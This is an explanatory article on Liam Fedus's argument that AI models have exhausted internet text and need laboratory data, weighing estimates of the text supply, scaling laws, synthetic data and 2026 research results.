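# Liam Fedus's argument that training on internet text is reaching its limits

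## What Fedus claims and where the argument comes from

Liam Fedus is an AI researcher who trained as a physicist and helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. In 2025 he co-founded Periodic Labs, a Californian company that runs physical experiments and trains AI models on the results. He argues that internet text, the source of most of chatbots' knowledge, is not enough by itself for AI to make new scientific discoveries. He says that the best AI models have used up the internet's supply of text, and that text cannot settle most open questions about the physical world, such as how a compound that nobody has yet made would behave. He concludes that the missing data has to come from laboratories.

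The claims depend on one another less than their order suggests. Fedus could be wrong about the supply of text and still be right about its limits, because an internet with ten times as much text would still contain no results from experiments that nobody has run. Text could also run short, and AI companies might replace it with something cheaper than a laboratory, such as computer simulations or text that models write themselves.

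### The launch statement

Periodic Labs made the argument public on 30 September 2025 in a statement introducing the company. The statement was in the company's name, but Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* credited Fedus with the view of what the next breakthrough in AI requires. The statement begins by describing science as a process in which people guess how the world might be, run experiments and learn from the results. Intelligence is "necessary, but not sufficient" for this, because an idea adds to knowledge only when someone finds that it agrees with reality. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the passage that October in *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025).

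The company then estimated that the internet, though vast, is finite and holds about 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, and an English word makes one or two of them, so this is about 5 to 10 trillion words. (Other estimates are much higher.) The company wrote that the best models had "fully exhausted" this supply. The trade press repeated the claim the next day without comment, for example in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for ‘Scientific AI Advances’* (2025). Researchers can still look for better ways to use the same text. The company compared this to re-reading a textbook, which may well bring new insights, but a scientist eventually has to try an idea to see if it holds. Periodic therefore argues that AI developers cannot get everything they need from old text, though they can get more out of it.

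The company's remedy is the autonomous laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry out much of the work. According to the statement, a single experiment can yield gigabytes of data that exist nowhere else. The laboratory also produces negative results, from sound experiments that did not turn out as hoped, and it gives an AI system a way to act on its ideas. Ten trillion tokens of English fill roughly 40 terabytes, so 40,000 experiments at a gigabyte each would match that whole supply of text by volume. But raw instrument readings contain a lot of repetition and noise, and a gigabyte of them may reduce to a handful of useful numbers.

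The company's first big target is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than any known today. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The record at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, or minus 138 degrees Celsius.

### From particle physics to Periodic Labs

Fedus studied physics at MIT, where he worked on a detector meant to sense the direction of incoming dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Working out a particle's direction and energy from raw detector readings is in effect a machine learning problem, and he met it again as a graduate student in particle physics, reconstructing particle tracks for CERN. This account comes from a Chinese report of an October 2026 podcast, 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), whose title means roughly that after mathematics, AI should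 go to the laboratory. In an earlier podcast, No Priors' *AI for Atoms* (2026), Fedus recalled why so many physicists of his generation moved into AI. After the discovery of the Higgs boson, he said, progress in high-energy physics depended on building the next apparatus. His later argument may reflect his experience of watching a field full of clever people wait for new data.

Fedus joined Google's AI research group, Google Brain, in its early years and worked on making models larger. With Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer, he designed the Switch Transformer, a 2021 language model with more than a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It limited the computation needed by using only part of the network for each token. He moved to OpenAI in 2022, took charge of post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into a useful one) in October 2024, and left in March 2025. He spent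 years building some of the largest models, so he is unlikely to dismiss the benefits of size.

His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, led the materials and chemistry team at Google DeepMind and the work behind GNoME, a system that in 2023 predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. Maini (2026) points out in *Periodic Labs* that GNoME stopped at prediction, and that most predicted materials fail when a chemist tries to make them. Fedus also noticed that GNoME chose its own next calculations but didn't use language models, and he and Cubuk agreed that the two should be combined. They founded the company in May 2025. Fedus says they could not have done it with the AI of 2022, which was too weak at correcting its own errors and using tools.

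### Who gains if the argument is right

Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round, announced with the launch statement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the round. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the company's law firm, lists Nvidia, Accel, DST Global and Felicis among the other investors, and individuals such as Jeff Bezos, Eric Schmidt, Jeff Dean and Elad Gil. Maini puts the company's value after that round at $1.3 billion. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a further $750 million in funding in 2026, at a value of $7.5 billion.

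All of these people have a stake in the argument. Periodic plans to sell its models to manufacturers, with semiconductor firms among the first customers. If general-purpose models could learn physics and chemistry well enough from text, a start-up with its own furnaces would have much less to sell. Fedus has said openly that technology and capital are "intertwined" and that the company will speed up science most if it makes a great deal of money.

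The investors have repeated the argument in stronger terms. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, Anjney Midha (2025), the Andreessen Horowitz partner who announced the investment, wrote that the internet "has been exhausted" and that the industries Periodic could affect make up about $15 trillion of the world's output. He also changed the meaning of the token figure. The launch statement gives 10 trillion tokens as the size of the supply, while Midha gave it as the amount of text used to train the best models, so it is worth checking which quantity a second-hand source means. As evidence, he reported that earlier in 2025 he had helped test leading models at Stanford on analyzing data from condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, and found them "objectively terrible" and worse than human researchers. However, he published no scores in the announcement, and the models he tested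 are now well over a year old.

Fedus's interviewers are not neutral either. Midha conducted the longest interview, which a16z published on 1 October 2025. Elad Gil, who interviewed him for No Priors in April 2026, had invested in the company. Brendan Foody, who hosted the October 2026 podcast, founded Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. None of this makes the argument wrong. Fedus gave up a senior post at OpenAI to act on it, and people often start companies because of something they already believe. But the argument needs support from people who do not profit from it. Other start-ups, such as Radical AI, also hold that the scientific literature contains too little good experimental data, but their agreement adds little because they sell much the same remedy.

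### How a chatbot is made

Fedus bases his case for laboratories on his account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT. He gave that account to Midha in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution reissued as *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*.

The first stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage uses most of the internet text and gives the model its broad knowledge. The resulting model continues documents, which can make it awkward to use. Fedus gives the example of a user who wanted a poem in a certain style and had to write something like the opening of an article about a famous author's newly discovered lost poem, then let the model continue from there.

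Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Engineers first train it on examples of requests with good replies. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. The score comes from a reward function, a rule or measurement for rating each attempt. For the first ChatGPT, people chose the reply they preferred from each pair. The engineers trained a second model on these choices to predict human preferences, and used its predictions as the reward function.

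This worked well enough to launch a product, but the reward function favoured a friendly and helpful manner and could not measure whether mathematics was correct or code would run. According to 机器之心, Fedus said that such preferences capture style, intent and form. Early versions of ChatGPT were therefore poor at mathematics. Fedus thinks a model gets good at what its makers reward, and they had not rewarded correctness.

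The next step was to use rewards that a computer can check. Fedus's simplest example is the question "What is 2 plus 2?" The answer is known to be 4, so a short program can grade every attempt, and developers can train heavily on such problems without rewarding confident wrong answers. For code, the program runs a set of tests and checks whether they go from failing to passing, which takes a few ordinary processors and almost no time. Fedus attributes the great improvement in mathematics and programming since 2022 to these rewards and to models that reason at length before they answer.

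Events have since supported Fedus on this point. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, some with proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Mathematics has a built-in way to check answers, as 机器之心 remarks, and AI has advanced fastest there. But the results also suggest that a shortage of text need not stop progress in fields where a good way to check answers can substitute for new text. Even if the best models had already exhausted the internet by September 2025, AI still made extraordinary progress in mathematics in the year that followed.

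Most questions in physics and chemistry have no such grader, and Fedus wants to use laboratory experiments as one. At Periodic, a model can read papers, write code and run simulations based on quantum mechanics, but an experiment determines the score that counts. The company's first laboratory mixes powders of known materials, heats them to make new ones and measures the results. When a simulation and a measurement disagree, the company corrects the simulation. Fedus says, "Nature is our RL environment", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The obvious drawback is that experiments in a furnace take longer than software tests.

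Laboratory data also enters through mid-training, which continues pre-training on chosen material. AI companies first used it to update models on events after their last copy of the internet. Periodic uses it to add descriptions of crystal structures, simulation results and accounts of how particular materials were made. The company still depends on internet text because it starts from existing models, including open ones that had already learned from tens of trillions of tokens. Fedus told No Priors that this gives the models a strong head start and that they need far fewer experiments than a model that began from nothing.

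### What Fedus says about scaling

AI companies have relied for years on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in which a model's error falls predictably as its data, size or computing power grows. Midha raised the natural objection by asking Fedus why the usual methods wouldn't eventually master physics if error keeps falling.

Fedus answered that scaling laws "empirically seem to continue to hold" and that he does not dispute them. He questions what the error measures. Researchers usually test a model on material similar to its training distribution, the range of material it learned from. A model trained on the internet gets predictably better at internet text, but this is little evidence of progress on a different kind of problem. He imagines a coding model that improves until it can write the software for its own successors. Such a model might help a cancer researcher with data analysis,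 but it would not cure cancer, because it would lack the knowledge and would never have practised on the problem.

Cubuk added that extra data can improve performance much more slowly on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which error is proportional to the amount of data raised to a small negative power. Suppose, for illustration, that the power is −0.1 for familiar tasks. Ten times the data then cuts the error by about a fifth. If the power is −0.01 for tasks far from the training distribution, the same tenfold increase cuts the error by only about 2 percent, and a reduction of a fifth would take ten billion times the data. Cubuk says that he and Fedus saw this pattern in their own work on image models, where performance on unfamiliar tasks improved, but sometimes with "such a small slope that it's basically useless".

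Both founders therefore want to keep scaling, but with data closer to the problems they care about. Fedus expects the physical sciences to develop their own scaling laws. He hopes these will justify much larger programmes of experiments, just as the scaling laws for language models led investors to pay for ever more computing power.

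## Whether the supply of internet text is used up

Periodic said in its launch statement that the internet has about 10 trillion tokens of text. This is the easiest of Fedus's claims to check, because independent researchers have estimated the same quantity and several AI developers publish how many tokens they train on. Both kinds of evidence suggest that the figure is much too low for the whole internet, though it may be about right for the best text.

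### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is thirty times Periodic's figure, and the bottom of the range is ten times that figure.

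The full calculation is in the revised version of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), *Will we run out of data?*. They started from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the indexed web comes to a little over 400 trillion tokens. (Their median is 510 trillion, because they combined ranges of values rather than single numbers.) Based on studies of filtering, they judged that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Finally, they multiplied the result by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

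The last step affects the comparison with Periodic. If the 10 trillion tokens are all different text, they should be compared with the 50 to 200 trillion, which is 5 to 20 times as much.

An older estimate from the same researchers matches Periodic's claim exactly. In 2022 they estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that models would use them all by 2024. They assumed good training text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Periodic may or may not have had the 2022 number in mind.

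### How much text developers use

Some models had been trained on more than 10 trillion tokens well before Periodic made its claim. The Chinese company Alibaba described a training set of 36 trillion tokens in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), four months before the claim. The largest figure among recent open models is 45 trillion, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The table also includes *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026).

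| Quantity | Trillions of tokens | Multiple of Periodic's 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3*, August 2026 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| *Kimi K2*, July 2025 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (Pro version), June 2026 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Microsoft AI, June 2026, with mid-training | 33.6 | 3.4 |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report*, May 2025 | 36 | 3.6 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, September 2026 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Usable stock, counting repeated passes (Villalobos and colleagues) | 300 | 30 |
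| Indexed web, unfiltered (Villalobos and colleagues) | 510 | 51 |
| Whole web, including pages behind logins (Villalobos and colleagues) | 3,100 | 310 |

These totals do not all count the same thing. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens include material with images, and text alone makes up seven eighths of them, or about 39 trillion. Alibaba doubled its token count partly by going from 29 languages to 119, and it used an image-reading model to recover text from PDFs. The amount of text in a token also varies. *Motif 3* reports that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion if the text were split the way other recent models split it.

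Most totals also count a text again each time the model trains on it, so a trillion tokens used three times count as three trillion. The tables in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) show this by listing the size of each source, the number of passes and the product of the two.

The size of the supply also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Microsoft AI removes exact copies, then pages that are at least 80 percent similar, then pages that a website generated from one template. It also removes some of the documents that different people wrote independently but that mean nearly the same thing, such as students' answers to a standard programming exercise. A developer with looser rules would get more text from the same crawl, but its model would learn less from each page.

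Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens of text behind logins. Using this text would be a serious breach of privacy, its quality is probably low, and competing companies own different parts of it. Because they expected demand for text to more than double every year, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

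Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether "the best models" have used everything. OpenAI and Google did not publish training-set sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, for instance, and open developers disclose only some details about their data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 releases of models that anyone can download and found that 37 gave the size of the training data, but only three adequately described its mix of subjects and two its mix of languages. People who repeat the claim that the supply is used up don't always use the same number. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, wrote in June 2026 that leading models of 2025 used about 15 trillion tokens and that the supply had "largely run dry".

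### When the text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues expected models to use the full stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The date depends on how developers use their computing power. Many train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. If they do this moderately, the text runs out in 2027, and if they do it to an extreme degree, it would already have run out in 2025. So an expert could have defended something like Periodic's claim when the company made it, but only by assuming the extreme case.

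This forecast assumed that training sets would keep growing about 2.4 times a year, but the published ones have grown more slowly. Between Qwen3 in May 2025 and DeepSeek's model in September 2026, the largest figure in the table rose by a quarter. At the assumed rate, it would have more than tripled. Training sets would grow from 45 trillion tokens to 300 trillion around the end of 2028 at that rate. At the recent pace, reaching 300 trillion would take more than ten years.

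The slowdown may mean that good new text is getting hard to find, which would support Fedus's argument, or that developers have found better uses for their computing power than training on more text. But two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the companies with the largest budgets may have kept enlarging their training sets without publishing the sizes.

### Peak data

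Researchers use the term "data wall" for the point at which a shortage of new text slows the progress of models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known warning about it in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said AI had reached "peak data" and compared data to a fossil fuel. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet. He expected pre-training as then practised to end, but he did not expect AI to stop improving. He named agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible successors to pre-training.

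The best evidence for this view is that computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training quadruples each year. At those rates, a developer would have 64 times the computing power after three years and 9 percent more text. Even if Periodic's figure is ten times too low, this growth would use up the difference within a few years unless developers find another use for the computing power.

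### Reading the same text again

The simplest thing to do is to train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of this in 2023, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain their formula. If a developer has U tokens and makes R extra passes over them, the result is worth as much as

U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

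tokens of new text, where R\* is a constant fitted to experiments. Take R\* as 15 for illustration. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, nearly as good as new material. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.

Later work showed that the formula underestimates the harm from heavy repetition. Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes, a model's error on new text starts to rise because the model is memorising its training text. The formula cannot represent this rise, and they note that Muennighoff's team left out most such runs when fitting the formula. Lovelace and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with the model's size relative to its text. They also tested the training plans based on each formula. With 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, a large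 model trained on the text for three passes did clearly better than a model a third of its size trained for ten.

Better training methods can reduce the damage. One is weight decay, which pushes a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about thirty times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited computing power, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well as their best combination. A single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the group's benefit. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay and also hid random words from the model during training, which they estimated was as useful as having 1.3 times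 as much text.

If a fivefold gain held for the largest models, Periodic's 10 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 50 trillion, more than any training set in the table. But Kim's team ran its main experiments on 200 million tokens, less than 1/200,000 of what DeepSeek used. Their curves suggest that the gain lasts as the amount of text grows, but they have not shown this at anything close to the scale of the largest models.

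### Text written by models

Another option is to produce more text, but paying people to write it would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

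Developers now use such text, called synthetic data, on a large scale. Much of it starts from something a person wrote. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes giving a model pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and having it write questions and answers based on each page, with the option to skip poor pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion are synthetic, mostly rephrased web text. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models released with their training data, the collection of web and question-answering text makes up only a quarter of the published data by volume. The rest includes worked mathematics, reasoning about code, planning, games and rewritten text.

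A model trained on other models' output can lose information about how people write. Rare expressions and ideas drop out first, and over several rounds of training the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing in human text reduces the problem, and that synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. DeepSeek's engineers remove the output of weaker models and poor machine translations from their training text. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* they call this material "implicit duplication", because it mostly restates what is already in the training data.

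Microsoft AI left synthetic text out of pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. It still trained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, news and code, and the finished model scored 97 percent on a 2025 competition for strong school mathematicians. That total is three times Periodic's figure for the supply, which casts doubt on the figure, although some of the material was licensed rather than taken from the open internet and the total may include repeated passes. Microsoft's experience also supports part of Fedus's case. Its researchers report that once a model has seen all the unique content in a training set, further tokens bring little benefit, and that larger models reach this point sooner.

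### Practice in place of reading

Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage, because the new information comes from scoring a model's attempts rather than from more text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a task as a problem, an environment to work in and a way to verify the result. To make a programming task, AI agents take a public software project, choose a starting point and write tests for a new feature. Other agents attempt the task, and another inspects it for errors and loopholes. The tasks still depend on software that people wrote, but a single project can supply many of them.

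DeepSeek used standard training algorithms at this stage and credits essentially all of the improvement to more numerous, varied and checkable tasks. Microsoft AI also reports steady gains over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, starting from a model that had not been trained on examples of other AI systems' reasoning. The gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the training effort, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much effort as the one before.

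This is the strongest evidence that the data wall need not stop progress, though it comes mostly from mathematics and programming.

### Whether a shortage has slowed progress

Little in the public record since September 2025 suggests that a lack of text has held models back. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the improvement, but pre-training has improved as well. The base version of DeepSeek's September model has about a third as many parameters as its earlier flagship, and matches or beats it on several tests of coding and general knowledge. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training text. On one test of factual recall, the smaller model scored 42 percent, against 55 for the earlier flagship.

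Developers can also build larger models without finding more text. Kimi (2026) announced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times the size of Kimi K2. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the model's developers argue that open models had neglected pre-training, and report that the new model makes about 2.5 times better use of added scale than Kimi K2. Villalobos and colleagues had calculated that enlarging models on a fixed stock of text could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off.

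Even so, models might have improved faster with more good text. A shortage could raise developers' costs long before it halted progress, and developers now put a great deal of work into filtering text, rewriting it and building tasks.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that leading developers have already trained on most of the text that is easy to get and good to learn from. It does not support the claim that the supply is "fully exhausted", and it gives even less support to the idea that progress must stop. Fedus makes the first two claims but not the third. His company overstated how little text is left, but its comparison with re-reading a textbook allows for further gains from old material, and he accepts that scaling laws still hold. Villalobos and colleagues, who do not run a laboratory, give some support to his view of what comes next. They thought that synthetic data and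 more efficient training would probably overcome the shortage of text. They added that learning from the real world, including from experiments, "will probably become necessary at some point" if models are to surpass what people know about it.

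## Why text may not teach a model physical facts

Villalobos and colleagues expected models to need experiments once they had learned what people already know. Fedus goes further, arguing that text is a poor way to learn even what scientists have already measured. Because he objects to what scientists write down, more text of the same kind would not solve the problem. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution reissued, he said that published measurements are noisy, that papers rarely report failures, and that a model must be able to act to do science.

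### Gaps and errors in the literature

An engineer at Periodic looked up the published values of one physical property and found they spanned many orders of magnitude. Fedus, who did not name the property, said that a model trained on such values can at best reproduce the spread. Cubuk gave the example of formation enthalpy, roughly the energy that atoms absorb or release when they form a compound. He said the experimental values are so noisy that a model trained on them can't predict the next one well enough. Midha used the same example when explaining his investment.

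According to 机器之心, Fedus said in his October 2026 podcast that some of the noise arises because two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and because papers often leave out important details. For example, a phrase like "we synthesised this material" can omit many choices the chemists made about how to do it.

Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces random error to about a tenth of that in a single measurement, but it doesn't correct for details missing from the papers. If most groups used slightly damp powder and none of them mentioned it, a thousand papers could report similar values that are wrong for dry powder. Fedus probably goes too far when he says that a model can only reproduce the spread of published values. A model that reasons can compare methods, discard measurements from a flawed technique and check the rest against theory, much as the author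 of a review article does, but it can't recover a condition that nobody recorded.

The lack of negative results also makes it hard for a model to learn which conditions fail. Suppose a compound forms only between 800 and 900 degrees, and chemists publish their successes at 820, 850 and 880. Those papers don't show that 950 degrees fails, so a model can't learn the limit from them. Reported failures would also need a record of the conditions to be useful because, as Cubuk pointed out, a procedure that fails for one chemist may work for another who does something slightly differently.

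Neither founder named a dataset that an outsider could check, but chemists with no stake in Periodic have documented similar problems. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied metal oxides that chemists grow using organic molecules called amines. In the reported compounds, 17 percent of the amines appeared 79 percent of the time. The team then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found that the popular choices were no more likely to succeed than the others. Models trained on these random experiments also did better than models trained on larger sets of experiments that people had chosen.

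Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) tested the value of failures in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*. They trained a model on reactions from their laboratory's old notebooks, including many that had never worked well enough to publish. When they tried new ingredients, the model predicted the conditions for forming crystals with a success rate of 89 percent. This supports Fedus on the value of negative results, but it also suggests that some of them can be obtained more cheaply from existing laboratory notebooks.

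### Ideas that only an experiment can test

Fedus also argues that a perfect record of past science would still leave some questions open. He calls this gap epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that new information could remove. In the October podcast he imagined a superintelligent system that surveys everything people know, discards claims that contradict each other, runs simulations and arrives at several hypotheses about the world. He said that if the system can't test them, it can only go on thinking. Cubuk made the same point about people, saying that someone shut in a room who can't try things and correct mistakes won't discover anything important, however clever they are.

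This is hard to dispute for questions that existing evidence really leaves open, but people don't always know which questions those are. Paul Dirac predicted the positron from an equation in 1931, the year before Carl Anderson found it in a cloud chamber photograph. A model that had read every physics paper might likewise find answers by combining results that nobody had put together.

The argument also doesn't show that the model itself must run the experiment. If a university runs it and publishes a full account, the next model can learn the result from text. Fedus would presumably answer that universities don't publish full accounts, but then the argument again depends on gaps in the literature.

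### Whether scale would make up for poor data

Fedus accepts that scaling laws hold for material like the training text, but he and Cubuk doubt that the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems in physics. A simple formula shows how much the rate of improvement matters:

error = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. Error falls faster when b is larger. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply the data by 2^(1/b), which is, for example, about 10 if b is 0.3 and about a million if b is 0.05. Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate is that the usable stock of text is only about seven times the largest published training set. Training on all of it would cut the error by about 43 percent if b is 0.3 and 9 percent if b is 0.05.

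Cubuk did not name the paper in which he had seen such small slopes. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They took three large databases of crystals whose energies other researchers had calculated from quantum mechanics. They removed every crystal containing a given element, trained models on the rest and had the models predict the formation energies of the removed crystals. They did the same with groups of elements and types of crystal symmetry, for more than 700 tests in all.

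Most of the tests were easy. In one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 in 85 percent of the tests that left out a single element, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 percent. The models did well because most of the "new" crystals closely resembled ones they had already seen. When the researchers removed magnesium, for example, 76 percent of the missing crystals still lay in a region that the training data covered well. So a material can be new to a model without being out of distribution in any important sense, which counts against a simple reading of Cubuk's argument.

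Compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were much harder to predict, and more data helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 crystals to a million made the error on hydrogen compounds five times larger. This is worse than the small slope Cubuk described. Li and colleagues suggest that the models fit the chemistry in their training data too closely.

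Li's team also disputes a claim in the GNoME paper, which Cubuk co-wrote, that the ability to make good predictions for crystals with five or more elements emerges with scale. The paper's training data contained no such crystals, but Li's team found that 92 percent of them fell within the region the data covered, and that simple decision trees could predict them too.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The study used calculated energies, so it did not test the effect of noisy measurements. Its models were also small and built for one task. The study's only language model did worst in most of the tests that left out an element, possibly because it treated element symbols as unrelated words. A modern chatbot's training data includes many textbooks on fluorine, so removing fluorine from a database would not make the element unfamiliar to the chatbot.

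The errors on hydrogen and oxygen compounds were largely systematic. The predictions were too high but still ranked the materials in roughly the right order. A simple correction can fix much of an error like that, and a few good values from the unfamiliar region might be enough to find it. This suggests a compromise between more scale and more experiments, because a small amount of data from the right place could help more than a million examples from elsewhere.

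### Other sources of physical knowledge

Several researchers agree with Fedus that text is limited but would replace it with something other than a laboratory. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They pointed to AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

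Silver and Sutton's view is broader than Fedus's, because they think an agent can learn from any environment that gives feedback, including a computer. They also imagine AI agents that suggest real experiments, for instance to find a new material. They differ from Fedus mostly on how often an agent needs the physical world. An agent could write software indefinitely without learning the melting point of a new alloy.

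Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that text carries too little information about the world and that machines should learn from video. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 100 trillion bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He wants AI systems to build world models, which predict what will happen next. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After additional training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could direct robot arms to pick up and move unfamiliar objects.

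A model can probably learn more from video than from text about how objects fall, roll and break, but video doesn't contain the answers to Fedus's questions. Ordinary cameras can't record how the electrons in a new crystal behave at 100 kelvin, and there is no video of compounds that don't exist yet.

Computer simulation is a more direct alternative to laboratory experiments. It addresses two of Fedus's complaints, because researchers can calculate every material in the same way and keep the poor results along with the good ones. It is also practical on a large scale. The databases in Li and colleagues' study contain between 76,000 and about a million entries. Fedus relies on simulation too. He said on the October podcast that one reason for starting with materials was that good simulators already exist for many of them.

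The founders object that simulations leave things out. Some properties depend on defects and on the arrangement of tiny grains inside a material, and Cubuk says current methods can't simulate many of these details. He chose superconductivity partly because it depends more on the basic crystal. But physicists still disagree about how the copper-based superconductors that hold the temperature record work, so it is hard to calculate how a new one would behave. Simulation errors also tend to be systematic, so running a simulation a million times does not average them out.

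General-purpose models with good tools might also do much of science without learning from special data. In this view, a model needs to know which program to run and how to judge the output, and it can learn both from text. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can work directly in professional scientific software to inspect data and explore results. The 2026 results in mathematics and biology give some evidence on whether text and tools are enough.

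### What the 2026 results show

Mathematics fits Fedus's account well, because a computer can check a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI used an internal model to direct about 10,000 AI agents, which took around 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. Each result in the 722 manuscripts that followed in October took far less effort. 机器之心 reports that the average was about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT's most intensive thinking mode.

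The Navier–Stokes result also shows the limits of this kind of checking. The proof settles a question about equations that treat a fluid as continuous. Real water consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it at very small scales, and a proof checker can't establish how water behaves at those scales.

Progress in biology has been slower, which Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) put down to the field's dependence on laboratory work. OpenAI has no stake in Periodic, but it agrees. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that ideas in mathematics and physics can often be judged "without touching the physical world", and then adds, "Biology is different." (Fedus would presumably say the same of much of physics.)

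That project connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best one cut production costs by 40 percent from the previous record. Both the experiments and the reading were essential. GPT-5 set the record within three rounds of getting a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. In an earlier project, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. The model suggested adding two known proteins that work together in a new way, and scientists tested the idea in the laboratory. In both cases text helped supply the ideas, and experiments showed which ones worked.

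Results in protein design are harder to reconcile with Fedus's argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins with reasoning and code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs are proteins that bind to a target in the body. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them and found that 35 (10.9 percent) bound. Every target had at least one success, but more than half of the successes were for a single target.

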